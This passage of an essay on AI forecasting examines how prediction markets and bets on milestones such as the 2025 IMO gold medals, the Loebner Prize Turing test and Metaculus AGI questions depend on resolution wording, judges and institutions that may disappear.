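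Answering such questions about wording is better than leaving people to forecast different events under the same title. Without an answer, their disagreement about the wording looks like a disagreement about AI, and the forecasting question is more likely to close unscored. But every clarification changes the value of forecasts people have already made. Someone who reasonably thought the market was about the 80% horizon could lose without being wrong about AI.

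It matters a lot when a market's creator adds a missing rule. Suppose a market on the 24-hour threshold depended on GPT-5.6 Sol and had no rule about cheating. Adding one in January would have changed the odds a little. After METR published its three estimates, the rule would decide the result, and the price would become a forecast of the creator's ruling. A creator who held a position in the market could then profit from their own decision.

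A platform should encourage clarifications early and restrict them once the evidence arrives. It seems fair for a question's creator to fill a gap in the criteria if the gap doesn't yet affect how any published result would be judged, as long as the site dates the change, keeps the old text visible and tells everyone who has forecast. Once a published result does depend on the gap, someone without a stake should decide how to interpret the criteria. If two reasonable readings give different answers, closing the question without an answer is usually fairer than choosing one. The platform can then open a separate question for each reading.

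A clarification can also change how much a forecaster should update their timeline. A forecaster who promised to move to 67% if a model passed the 24-hour mark might have assumed it would do so without cheating. If the judge later decides that cheating counts, a Yes becomes more likely and is weaker evidence. The forecaster should then publish new numbers for both outcomes before the question resolves, and keep the old ones visible.

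## The International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky's signpost was tested in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had scored enough points for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). By then, a $500 wager and at least five prediction markets also depended on whether an AI would win gold. Their rules differed, so the same exam answers resolved a market to Yes on one site and left Yes trading at a tenth of a cent on another.

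### The contest and the Grand Challenge

The Olympiad began in 1959. Each country sends six school students, who work alone with pen and paper on six problems. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangements). Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and problems 3 and 6 the hardest. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

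About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025), and the score they need depends on how everyone else does. In 2025 it was 35, or five complete solutions. In some years 28 points are enough, so a machine that always solves four problems could take silver for several years and then gold without having improved. Shortly before the 2025 contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, called medals a "fickle metric". The cutoff reflects how hard the problems are for people, which is different from how hard they are for machines.

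The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by researchers who work with proof-checking software, set out early rules for machine contestants. The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and answer with a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. It would have the same time as a student and unlimited computing power, but no internet access and no partial credit. Its developers would have to open-source it before the first day of the contest. Checking proofs in Lean would prevent disputes over marks, and early release would stop anyone from adjusting the system after seeing the problems.

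Nobody finalized these rules. By November 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who supported the challenge, was calling it basically inactive. Daniel Selsam, who had been driving it, had lost interest after deciding that plain-language mathematics was the way forward.

### What the two men predicted

Yudkowsky had the Grand Challenge in mind when he gave his figure of at least 16% in November 2021. He then noticed the open-source rule, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and said he would keep the same figure for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, settled on 8% for gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, by an AI built before that year's contest. He had first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs.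 He later described his first reaction as a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are.

Christiano was more confident about a different event. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the four contests. He thought a machine might reach gold by collecting points that happen to be easy for machines, since software can grind through many geometry problems as systems of equations. The hardest problems, especially those that need an idea invented for the occasion, seemed a better test. To avoid choosing the problem afterwards, he fixed a procedure:

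- Use problem 6.
- Use problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry.
- Also use problem 3 if it is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

Readers immediately found weaknesses in this forecast. One pointed out that Problem 3 from 2005, though hard for people, has a one-line proof for a machine with the right tool. Christiano replied that there might easily be a 10% chance of such a problem appearing in the hardest slot over four years, and a 50% chance that a serious project would then solve it. Multiplying those figures gives 5%, more than the 4% he had published for all routes combined. He kept the 4%, but said people could fairly mark him down if an AI solved such a problem.

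Another reader, who had served on the jury of a comparable contest in Romania, thought that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem, and that Christiano's 8% and 4% were too close together. The juror said that in the 2015 contest, for example, an AI built for the purpose might have scored 35 points without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem, which was combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 points and failed on the sixth problem, which was also combinatorics, though they were far more general than the AI the juror had imagined.

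Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, so nobody took the other side of Christiano's firmest prediction, and Christiano could earn no credit against Yudkowsky for getting it right.

### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported the first result close to gold. AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Christiano's rules allowed hand translation but not three days of solving time, so even a gold-medal score would not have settled the bet.

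It still moved the Manifold market on the bet to about 69% in July 2024. On the day of the announcement, the market's title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", because the old wording could have meant that the Olympiad that had just finished was the last to count. The price had reached 85% by early 2025.

It then fell to 45% in a copy from before the July contest. One reason may have been that leading language models scored under 5% on the American olympiad in March. Those models had learned to solve problems with a short numerical answer, and they often reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, which earns little credit from olympiad graders. Within two weeks a newer Google model scored about 25%, which some traders took as rapid progress and others as a sign that the model had seen the problems.

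### Gold in 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, so each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Unlike the 2024 systems, both models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) describes this change.

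OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark each proof independently and then agree on a score, while Google DeepMind worked with the Olympiad, whose coordinators marked the proofs and whose president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI also published its proofs, and nobody seems to have found a mistake serious enough to lose it the medal, although many readers complained about the terse, disjointed style.

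The companies also described their methods differently. OpenAI researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad and that the result came from general-purpose training and from letting the model think for hours. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions, which is similar to how students prepare.

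The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. He listed changes that would turn a team of bronze medallists into a team of gold medallists. A coach could give them several days, rewrite the questions, let them work together, submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if no answer was good enough. Graders can't detect most of these changes from a finished proof. Quiet withdrawal is a particular problem for signposts, because the public sees only successes if companies don't disclose their failed attempts.

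Some of Tao's changes, though, matter less for forecasting what AI will do in the world than they would in a competition. A company that can run many copies of a model in parallel and pick the best answer can also do so when it sells the model. Outside help from people would matter more, but both companies said their models had none during the exam.

### The same gold under different rules

Christiano explained how he would judge the bet in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, before the 2025 contest. His main rules were:

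- The AI could write its proofs in plain language or a formal one, but only complete solutions would count.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems. If its developers wouldn't say how long it took, he would generally assume it took longer.
- The software, settings and computers had to be ready before the contest. A company couldn't run a hundred systems at full length and report whichever won.
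- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.
- If the marks were seriously in doubt, he would settle on his own probability that a jury would have awarded full credit.

He doubted that most of the difficult cases would come up, and they didn't. He was interpreting his own bet, which is normally a bad idea, but the clause on grading favoured Yudkowsky.

A harder difference to resolve was that Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025. An AI that solved the July problems in December would fit Yudkowsky's words but not Christiano's, and Christiano said he would have given Yudkowsky's version about 10%. The market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged success, and one trader complained that this biased it towards Yes.

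Traders on Manifold also argued for weeks over whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. One opponent of this idea had bet 10,000 units of the site's currency on No. Christiano settled the argument by ruling that only the 2025 contest now counted. The July results then satisfied both men's wordings. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved Yes with Christiano's confirmation.

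Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. It accepted formal or plain-language proofs but required reliable publications to report the result within a month, which left little time for solutions to leak into a model's training data. Both companies easily met this deadline.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* added the condition that people outside the company could already use the model. It resolved No on 29 July. A trader objected that researchers had just got gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public Google model, by careful prompting. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled solutions many times, and that anyone who knows the answers can unintentionally nudge a model towards them. He then set his own signpost, promising to admit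 his error and pay Yes bettors twice what they would have won if the identical prompting method took the same models to gold or near it on the 2026 problems.

The largest gap came from markets whose resolution depended on other organizations' decisions. On Polymarket, traders exchanged about $1 million on whether "any AI gets a gold medal" in 2025, according to Struct's *ai wins math olympiad in 2025*. But the rules named two resolution sources, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, which rewards publicly shared models that reach gold standard in competitions it has approved. Neither company had entered a public model in either. In late trades No cost 99.9 cents, so someone who bought Yes because they correctly expected gold in July would have lost almost their entire stake.

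Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, as judges. In the spring of 2025 its Yes price was about 30 cents, while Manifold's traders gave gold roughly 70%. When one Manifold user asked about the difference, another suggested that the lower-priced markets were probably about open-source AI. If both prices were right, traders gave an AI that won gold only a 43% chance (30/70) of also satisfying the stricter judges. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI therefore came from differences in the markets' resolution criteria.

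Users of a Lean forum discussed whether the golds met the Grand Challenge. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, pointed out that Google DeepMind's model was proprietary, did not use Lean and could not be reproduced by outsiders. Another user suggested relaxing the requirements for Lean and open methods because the Olympiad had verified the proofs, which was much of what Lean was for. Thaman answered that nobody should waive agreed criteria after the fact. Buzzard said his challenge was "absolutely" meant to require proof-checking software and open methods, because he wanted to promote them. Those two requirements were obstacles for the many forecasters who had borrowed the challenge as a test of AI's ability.

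The $500 wager dates from 2023, when a user of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, that an AI would win gold by 2026. They took their terms from a Metaculus question, which required gold at the most recent Olympiad, but dropped its open-source condition. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. After the 2024 silver, the LessWrong user thought he was very likely to win. The 2025 golds appear to meet the terms.

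| Version of the question | Must the model be public? | Who decides | After the 2025 golds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge draft rules | Open source before the first day | Lean checks the proofs | Not met |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | No | Either man can acknowledge success | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | No | Market creator, from reliable publications | Both golds fit the rules |
| Manifold, public models | Yes, but not open source | Market creator | No |
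| Polymarket | Not stated, but both named sources require it | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | No traded at 99.9 cents |
| Vassar wager | No | The bettors, or Mowshowitz if they disagreed | Golds appear to meet the terms |

### The hardest problem stayed unsolved

Christiano's procedure picks a different problem in each of the two years when AI came close:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | Combinatorics | Number theory |
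| Problem 6 | Algebra | Combinatorics |
| "Hardest problem" under the procedure | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Solved by the leading AI systems? | No | No |

The exception for algebra mattered in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, so a simpler rule that always used problem 6 would have credited the AI with the hardest problem, setting aside the time it took. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution to its one very hard problem as brute force, which is what Christiano had feared if the hardest problem was algebra. The two problems the systems failed to solve in 2024 were both combinatorics.

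On the Brier score, where lower is better, his 4% forecast therefore scored 0.002 and his 8% forecast 0.85. Yudkowsky's 16% scored 0.71, so he won the comparison, although he too had thought gold unlikely. The reader who had posted an estimate of 30% in 2022 beat both of them with 0.49.

Christiano had planned for this combination when he promised to update somewhat less on a gold won without the hardest problems. If he hadn't, citing problem 6 after the contest would have sounded like an excuse.

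### Whether the five solved problems showed anything new

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest behind the medal had an unlucky set of problems. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated as hard as problem 6.

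AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. A version of Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, given enough time. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 in at least one of four attempts, each the best of 32 candidate solutions. So success on the five easier problems was close to what informed observers should have expected, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely fast progress. The contest had no problem of a difficulty in between, where people were most unsure. A forecaster can learn little from a signpost that had a real chance of going either way if the exam happens to include no problems in the range that matters.

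The proofs support the same conclusion. The third problem, the hardest one solved, can mostly be solved by trying obvious substitutions. The first needs a small geometric insight that a person can state in a sentence, but both models used paragraphs of algebra instead. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since each had only one submission and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so this was evidence that AI could meet a standard that only expert readers can apply.

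OpenAI's researchers emphasized how the model achieved the result. Alexander Wei said that models had progressed from problems that take top human competitors about six seconds, on an early school-mathematics test, to problems that take them one minute, ten minutes and now, on the Olympiad, 100 minutes. His colleague Noam Brown contrasted the model with earlier game-playing systems, which took years to build and did little besides play games. If they are right, the gold was stronger evidence about AI in general than a gold for AlphaProof would have been, because the same methods should help with other long problems.

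Some LessWrong readers doubted this because mathematical proofs can in principle be checked by machine, and training may have exploited that without producing a skill that carries over to work that is harder to judge. The term "general-purpose" can also describe a model that practised heavily on proofs. Gary Marcus noted that the new model had scored only slightly higher than DeepMind's 2024 systems, and that nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen evidence of its greater generality. Those doubts were reasonable in July 2025, because OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this ability for several months.

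The 2022 bet did not distinguish between specialised and general systems. Christiano had mainly expected gold, if it came, from a fairly traditional theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff, but it came from language models in a year with a high cutoff. Forecasters could have set a separate update for each kind of system. Suppose a forecaster started with a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and assigned a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to gold by a specialised system and 3 to gold by a general one. The forecast would rise to 29% in the first case and 50% in the second.

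Greg Burnham, who wrote both of Epoch AI's articles, came closest to making this distinction beforehand. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold in 2025. Nearly all of that probability came from scenarios in which the contest had at most one hard combinatorics problem and AlphaProof could grind out the rest. He said that such a medal would make headlines but not be much of an update. The contest did have one hard combinatorics problem, and he concluded afterward that the medal was not much of an update. But his forecast was about AlphaProof, and he admitted that he had not expected language models to get so much better at proofs so soon. His advance statement covers the difficulty of the problems better than the kind of system that solved them.

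Mathematicians and AI forecasters also disagreed about how far contest mathematics is from research. Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and being no use to any research mathematician there. The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants average 90 minutes a problem, while good research takes months or years. In the 2023 discussion of the Vassar wager, Christiano thought the Olympiad was not very far from the work that scientists need to do. He thought that a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, with a matching effort on data, would probably close the gap to AI that could transform research. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 fit his view better than the view that contests are far from research, if the unchecked results hold up.

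### What became of the promised updates

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seems to have said publicly how the medal changed his timeline. The closest statement is in Christiano's comment on Manifold, written when AI had reached only silver. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so at least part of his surprise came before the gold medal.

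A promise to move to a particular number can become outdated. Christiano's number was about 40%. By July 2025 ChatGPT had appeared, investment had soared, and many forecasters had already gone well past 40% for transformative AI by 2040 before the Olympiad. If Christiano had too, moving to 40% after the gold would have meant lowering his forecast. The likelihood ratio of 2 implied by his figures would have remained more useful, because he could apply it to whatever odds he gave the day before the contest. Even the ratio would need adjusting, because the silver and other results had already provided some of the same information.

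The year of the gold also matters. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano wrote that a gold that year would have made him expect transformative AI well before 2030. A reader asked how this fitted with his promise of 40% by 2040. The two statements are compatible if an early gold is much stronger evidence than a late one, but he had originally promised the same update for a gold in any year from 2022 to 2025.

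The LessWrong user who bet Vassar had wanted people to commit themselves in advance for much the same reason that forecasters set signposts. He suspected that many readers would otherwise absorb the result without noticing any surprise. He believed that once AI beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. He also said that if he lost, he would conclude that AI lacked good search algorithms, not computing power. Another participant thought that failure would show that the models needed to be bigger, so the two would have drawn opposite lessons if no AI had won gold.

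After OpenAI's announcement, one LessWrong commenter wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and gave anyone paying attention no reason to change their views. Others pointed out that the market had stood at about 40% shortly before. The commenter then showed a record of buying Yes at around 20%, which persuaded at least one critic. The record is much better evidence than an unsupported memory, but a purchase at 20% doesn't show that the buyer thought gold was obvious.

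### The question for 2026

An AI with a perfect score at an Olympiad must have solved the problem that Christiano's procedure picks, so a perfect score is a clearer signal than a medal, and it doesn't depend on the medal cutoff. The test would still need the safeguards in his rules, above all a system fixed before the contest and graders who would accept its proofs from a student. His 4% forecast expired with the 2025 contest, so a later perfect score would not change how that forecast resolved.

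Polymarket meanwhile went back to the old wording for 2026. Struct's *ai wins imo gold medal in 2026* describes a market with the same two resolution sources as the 2025 one, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. In June 2026, Yes was trading at 82 cents, but only 99 people had traded, for about $6,000 in total, so the price is weak evidence of what anyone believed. Some traders may have expected a public model to win under the AIMO Prize's rules, and others may have read "any AI gets a gold medal" without reading the rules.

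## Questions whose test or institution disappears

The Polymarket questions on the Olympiad relied partly on a Grand Challenge that was no longer active. Several other AI questions refer to a test that nobody runs any more or an institution that has closed, and people have kept forecasting some of them for years. The most widely cited of these refers to the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots.

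### The end of the Loebner Prize

The American inventor Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize in 1990 as a practical Turing test. Judges exchanged typed messages with a program and a person at the same time, then said which was which. Each year, the program that seemed most human won a bronze medal. Loebner also offered two awards that nobody ever won: a silver medal and $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and a gold medal and $100,000 for the first that could also deal with images and sound.

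*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the rules of the 2018 finals from archived web pages. Four judges questioned four programs and four people over four rounds of 25 minutes each. A program had to fool at least half the judges to win silver. Even a program so good that every judge could only guess would miss the medal 31% of the time.

The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, fell far short of that standard. Its creator, Steve Worswick, noted that a convincing program also has to hide some of its knowledge, since most people asked for the population of Norway wouldn't know it.

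Loebner died in 2016. In 2019 the organisers replaced the old format with an exhibition in Swansea, where members of the public voted for chatbots, knowing that none was a person. The contest did not return, yet Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031 and put only 0.5% on a date after 2100. Perhaps they didn't know that the contest had stopped, or perhaps they were forecasting when AI would be good enough to win it. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. It dates the resolution to October 2021 but the closing to March 2025, so staff may have settled the question in 2025 and backdated the answer.

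### Four criteria for "weakly general AI"

A much larger question still depends on the prize. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for the date of the first AI that could meet four criteria, and about 1,800 people have answered. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called such a system an AGI. A single program has to do all of the following:

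- Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the program must work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
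- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The words "of the type" allow the first criterion to be met after the contest ends, because nobody has to award a medal, but someone still has to run a comparable test. Metaculus staff have said they interpret the wording as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which excludes most casual demonstrations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes this criterion as the hardest of the four, since a judge who finds one weakness can keep pressing on it.

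According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every requirement except the Atari game as met in February 2026. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a Turing test equivalent to Loebner's, but the question requires a single model to do all of these. A newer model could presumably match all three results, but whether GPT-4.5's test was equivalent is disputable, and Metaculus has left the forecasting question open.

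The Winograd score is easy to check because the sentences are public, although a model may have seen them in training. The SAT criterion is harder to check, even though the mathematics is easy for current models, because it limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data and outsiders can't count them. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that no developer would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. Read literally, the limit could disqualify a model that is better at mathematics than any student. At least one later quotation of the criteria omits the limit, so Metaculus may have dropped it.

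Anyone can still test a model on *Montezuma's Revenge* cheaply. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o understood that it had to fetch a key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. *AtariBench* (2026) gave newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ten 30-second runs on each of 20 Atari games. Programs that were each trained for a single game were available for 16 of the 20, and they came first on 14. Half-minute runs don't show what a model could learn in 100 hours, and the comparison left out the newest models. Still, no general system appears to have explored all 24 rooms.

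So the game may be the only one of the four criteria that tests for an ability AI systems lack. The Turing test may be missing only a host, and the SAT only a record of the system's training.

### Whether forecasters were predicting AI or the resolution

The Decoder reported that the median date for this question was 2050 in early 2020. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. January 2026 has now passed, and the question is still open. The table gives more recent medians for this question and for a harder Metaculus question about "general AI".

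| Date of the figures | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

AI improved quickly between August 2025 and July 2026, but the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, possibly because forecasters expected AI to have the abilities but doubted that anyone would run the tests or confirm the results. The creator of the Manifold market on "weak AGI", who was also going to judge it, gave a similar reason for his own bet. He basically expected AI to qualify by the end of 2025, but he bet No because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it.

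Forecasts on single criteria offer some support for this explanation. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters gave a 60% chance. In Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the median of 61 forecasters was that AI would learn the game in under half an hour by February 2026, far faster than the main question requires. If both forecasts were about right, the two hardest criteria would have been met a year or more before April 2027. But different people answered each question, and a specialised program might satisfy the Montezuma's Revenge question.

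The general AI question also seems to support it at first. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its median shifted to a date eight months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI shifted to a date ten months later. News about AI that brought the harder milestone closer should have brought the easier one closer too.

However, the passage of time is enough to explain the delay. In August 2025, according to Metaculus, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 9 January 2026. When that day passed with the question still open, they had to discard that quarter. The new median was the date that split the remaining 75% in half. This was the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast, which fell between its median of April 2027 and its upper quartile of June 2030. If forecasters had spread their probability evenly between those two dates, the new median would be November 2028,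 or somewhat earlier if they had put more of it near the start. They could therefore have arrived at a date in 2028 without changing their minds about AI or Metaculus' procedures. The same months hardly affected the general AI forecast, because it had little probability on such early dates. Its lower quartile was October 2028 on Anthony's question page for 30 October 2025.

The October 2026 figures are the hardest to explain by doubts about resolution. According to Metaculus, in the three months after July the median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier and the median for general AI nearly two years earlier. Nobody revived the Loebner Prize in that time, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so forecasters may have expected faster progress. They may also have expected a developer to claim soon that it had met the criteria, in which case they were still partly forecasting how the questions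 would resolve.

Some forecasters may have ignored the criteria and answered a looser question about when AGI will arrive. In October 2025, the "key factors" that users had added to the weakly general AI page included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None of the top five mentioned the four tests. Few people had voted on these factors, and at least one looks like a joke, so they are weak evidence about 1,700 forecasters.

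The medians can't separate these explanations. Two linked questions could have done so, one on when an AI would first have the four abilities and the other on when Metaculus would declare the answer. The gap between their medians would have shown how much of the delay forecasters attributed to the resolution process.

### Three ways to resolve the general AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) relies less on particular institutions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on a broad test of knowledge and a set of programming problems. A "sufficiently similar" demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car. Manifold's question of the same name copies these criteria.

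The question resolves through whichever of these comes first:

- Someone demonstrates a system that meets every criterion.
- A developer makes a confident and credible statement that its system can meet them.
- A majority of a special committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, decides that a system meets them.

The original text of the weakly general AI question has the same elements, but its three-person vote applies only if people dispute whether a given system qualifies. In the general AI question, the committee can act without a demonstration or a claim. It could conclude from a robot's record in one place and a model's exam scores in another that one system could do everything.

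A developer's statement would come quickly, and the developer knows more about its system than anyone else. But the developer may also benefit from being first to claim AGI. One trader on the "weak AGI" market compared relying on industry experts to asking a car salesman how good the car is. The word "credible" is meant to address this, but the criteria don't specify who decides which statements are credible.

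The committee may also disappear. The general AI question has a closing date in December 2199, but its author has to sit on the committee and choose the other two members. On Manifold, the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several sister markets deleted their account, and traders had to consider copying a different market's outcome. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* defined AGI as AI that could in theory do any intellectual task a person can, but in November 2025 a moderator tied it to another market. This gives traders an answer, but they may win or lose under a definition they didn't bet on.

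### Closed institutions and withdrawn tests

Research institutes close too. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions for 2030 depends on a list of organisations that includes the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that shut in 2024. Such a question can still work after one organisation closes, but the closure makes a Yes less likely, because fewer organisations are left to trigger it or to make up the number it requires. A fixed group of people is more durable. In the question about Joe Carlsmith's judgment, for example, the researchers who would nominate the backup panel could still do so if Open Philanthropy closed.

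A benchmark can stop being a trusted measure even while it remains available. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. *AI 2027* had used this test of fixing software bugs for one of its predictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the reasons. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In July OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a related test.

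The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 82 of its 500 problems are faulty. If the faulty checks always rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* had predicted by mid-2025. A question about that threshold could still resolve, because anyone can run the test, but a Yes might partly reflect a model's memory of the expected answers. Forecasters who had promised to update their timelines would then have to decide whether to do so.

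Corrections to a test cause a different problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) has 43 problems in the hardest tier, which originally had 50. Suppose a model solves 22 of the 43. It would score 51% on the new version but 44% out of the original 50 if it got no credit for the other seven. A question about whether AI will pass 50% would therefore need to specify the version. Using the old version judges forecasters on the test they knew about, but keeps its errors. Using the new version gives better evidence about AI, but people who forecast earlier didn't know how hard it would be.

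### Repairs and their weaknesses

A question can ask whether an AI has an ability, so that it can be resolved even if nobody holds a particular contest. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Yudkowsky used similar wording for the Olympiad when he noticed the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. This wording removes the risk that a prize will end or that a company won't enter. However, a judge then has to decide what would have happened in a test that nobody ran, perhaps from private demonstrations and results on similar tasks. The date is also harder to settle, because a company's AI may have had the ability for months before anyone else knew.

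This wording works well when there is plenty of evidence about closely related tests. It would be reasonable to conclude that a current model can do SAT mathematics even if nobody has given it a particular exam paper. Fooling casual users is much weaker evidence that a model could fool a hostile expert for 25 minutes.

Archiving a test lets people run it later. The weakly general AI question benefits from this because SAT papers from 2015–2020 and the Atari game still exist. But a public archive also lets developers train on the answers, which is why the question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data. A trusted group could instead keep a private copy and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would reveal any later change. A contest's procedure also needs archiving. The surviving Loebner pages give the number and length of the rounds but don't make clear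 whether judges knew the people taking part, which matters because a judge could recognise a friend much more easily than a stranger.

Some questions allow for a replacement test. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* uses the Kurzweil–Kapor test, "or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If the answer is ambiguous, Manifold's moderators may decide it or cancel the market. This is better than no plan, but it leaves most of the decision about what counts as "equivalent" for later.

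The choice of successor can move a forecast by years. One natural replacement for the Loebner test is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which defines the test by its properties and doesn't depend on a particular host. Its 175 forecasters had a median of May 2029. Forecasters on the "silver" test had given a 60% chance that an AI would pass it by 2026. Different people made those forecasts at different times, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that forecasters considered the newer test much harder. A question writer who names a successor should therefore publish a forecast for each version.

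A standing committee can handle problems that a question's author didn't foresee and compare a new test with an old one when both are available. It needs a rule for replacing members, money for tests and a deadline for its decision. The published criteria for the general AI question include none of these for its committee. A single body for many questions, like the proposed resolution council, would cost less than separate panels and not depend on any question's author.

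For most signposts, a sensible order would be to use the original test, then a successor defined by its length, judges and rules, and then a committee that can decide only whether a substitute is close enough. If these fail, wording that refers to the ability itself instead of a particular test is a useful last resort, provided that the committee has to publish its evidence. After a stated date, the question should close without an answer.

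### What people lose when a question closes without an answer

The five people who forecast the Loebner silver medal lost little when Metaculus declined to score them. If the weakly general AI question closed the same way, about 1,800 people would lose their scores, and nobody could use six years of forecasts to learn who had been right. The early forecasts would be especially hard to interpret. A median of January 2026 looks wrong, but the forecasters may have been too optimistic about AI, or only about whether anyone would organise the tests.

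The problem would also affect questions that count from AGI's arrival. On one Metaculus question, 357 forecasters give a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Other questions cover employment, economic growth and the human population five years after AGI. Another 41 people have forecast the number of years between the silver Turing test and AGI. Metaculus can't score any of these forecasts if it never settles the starting date.

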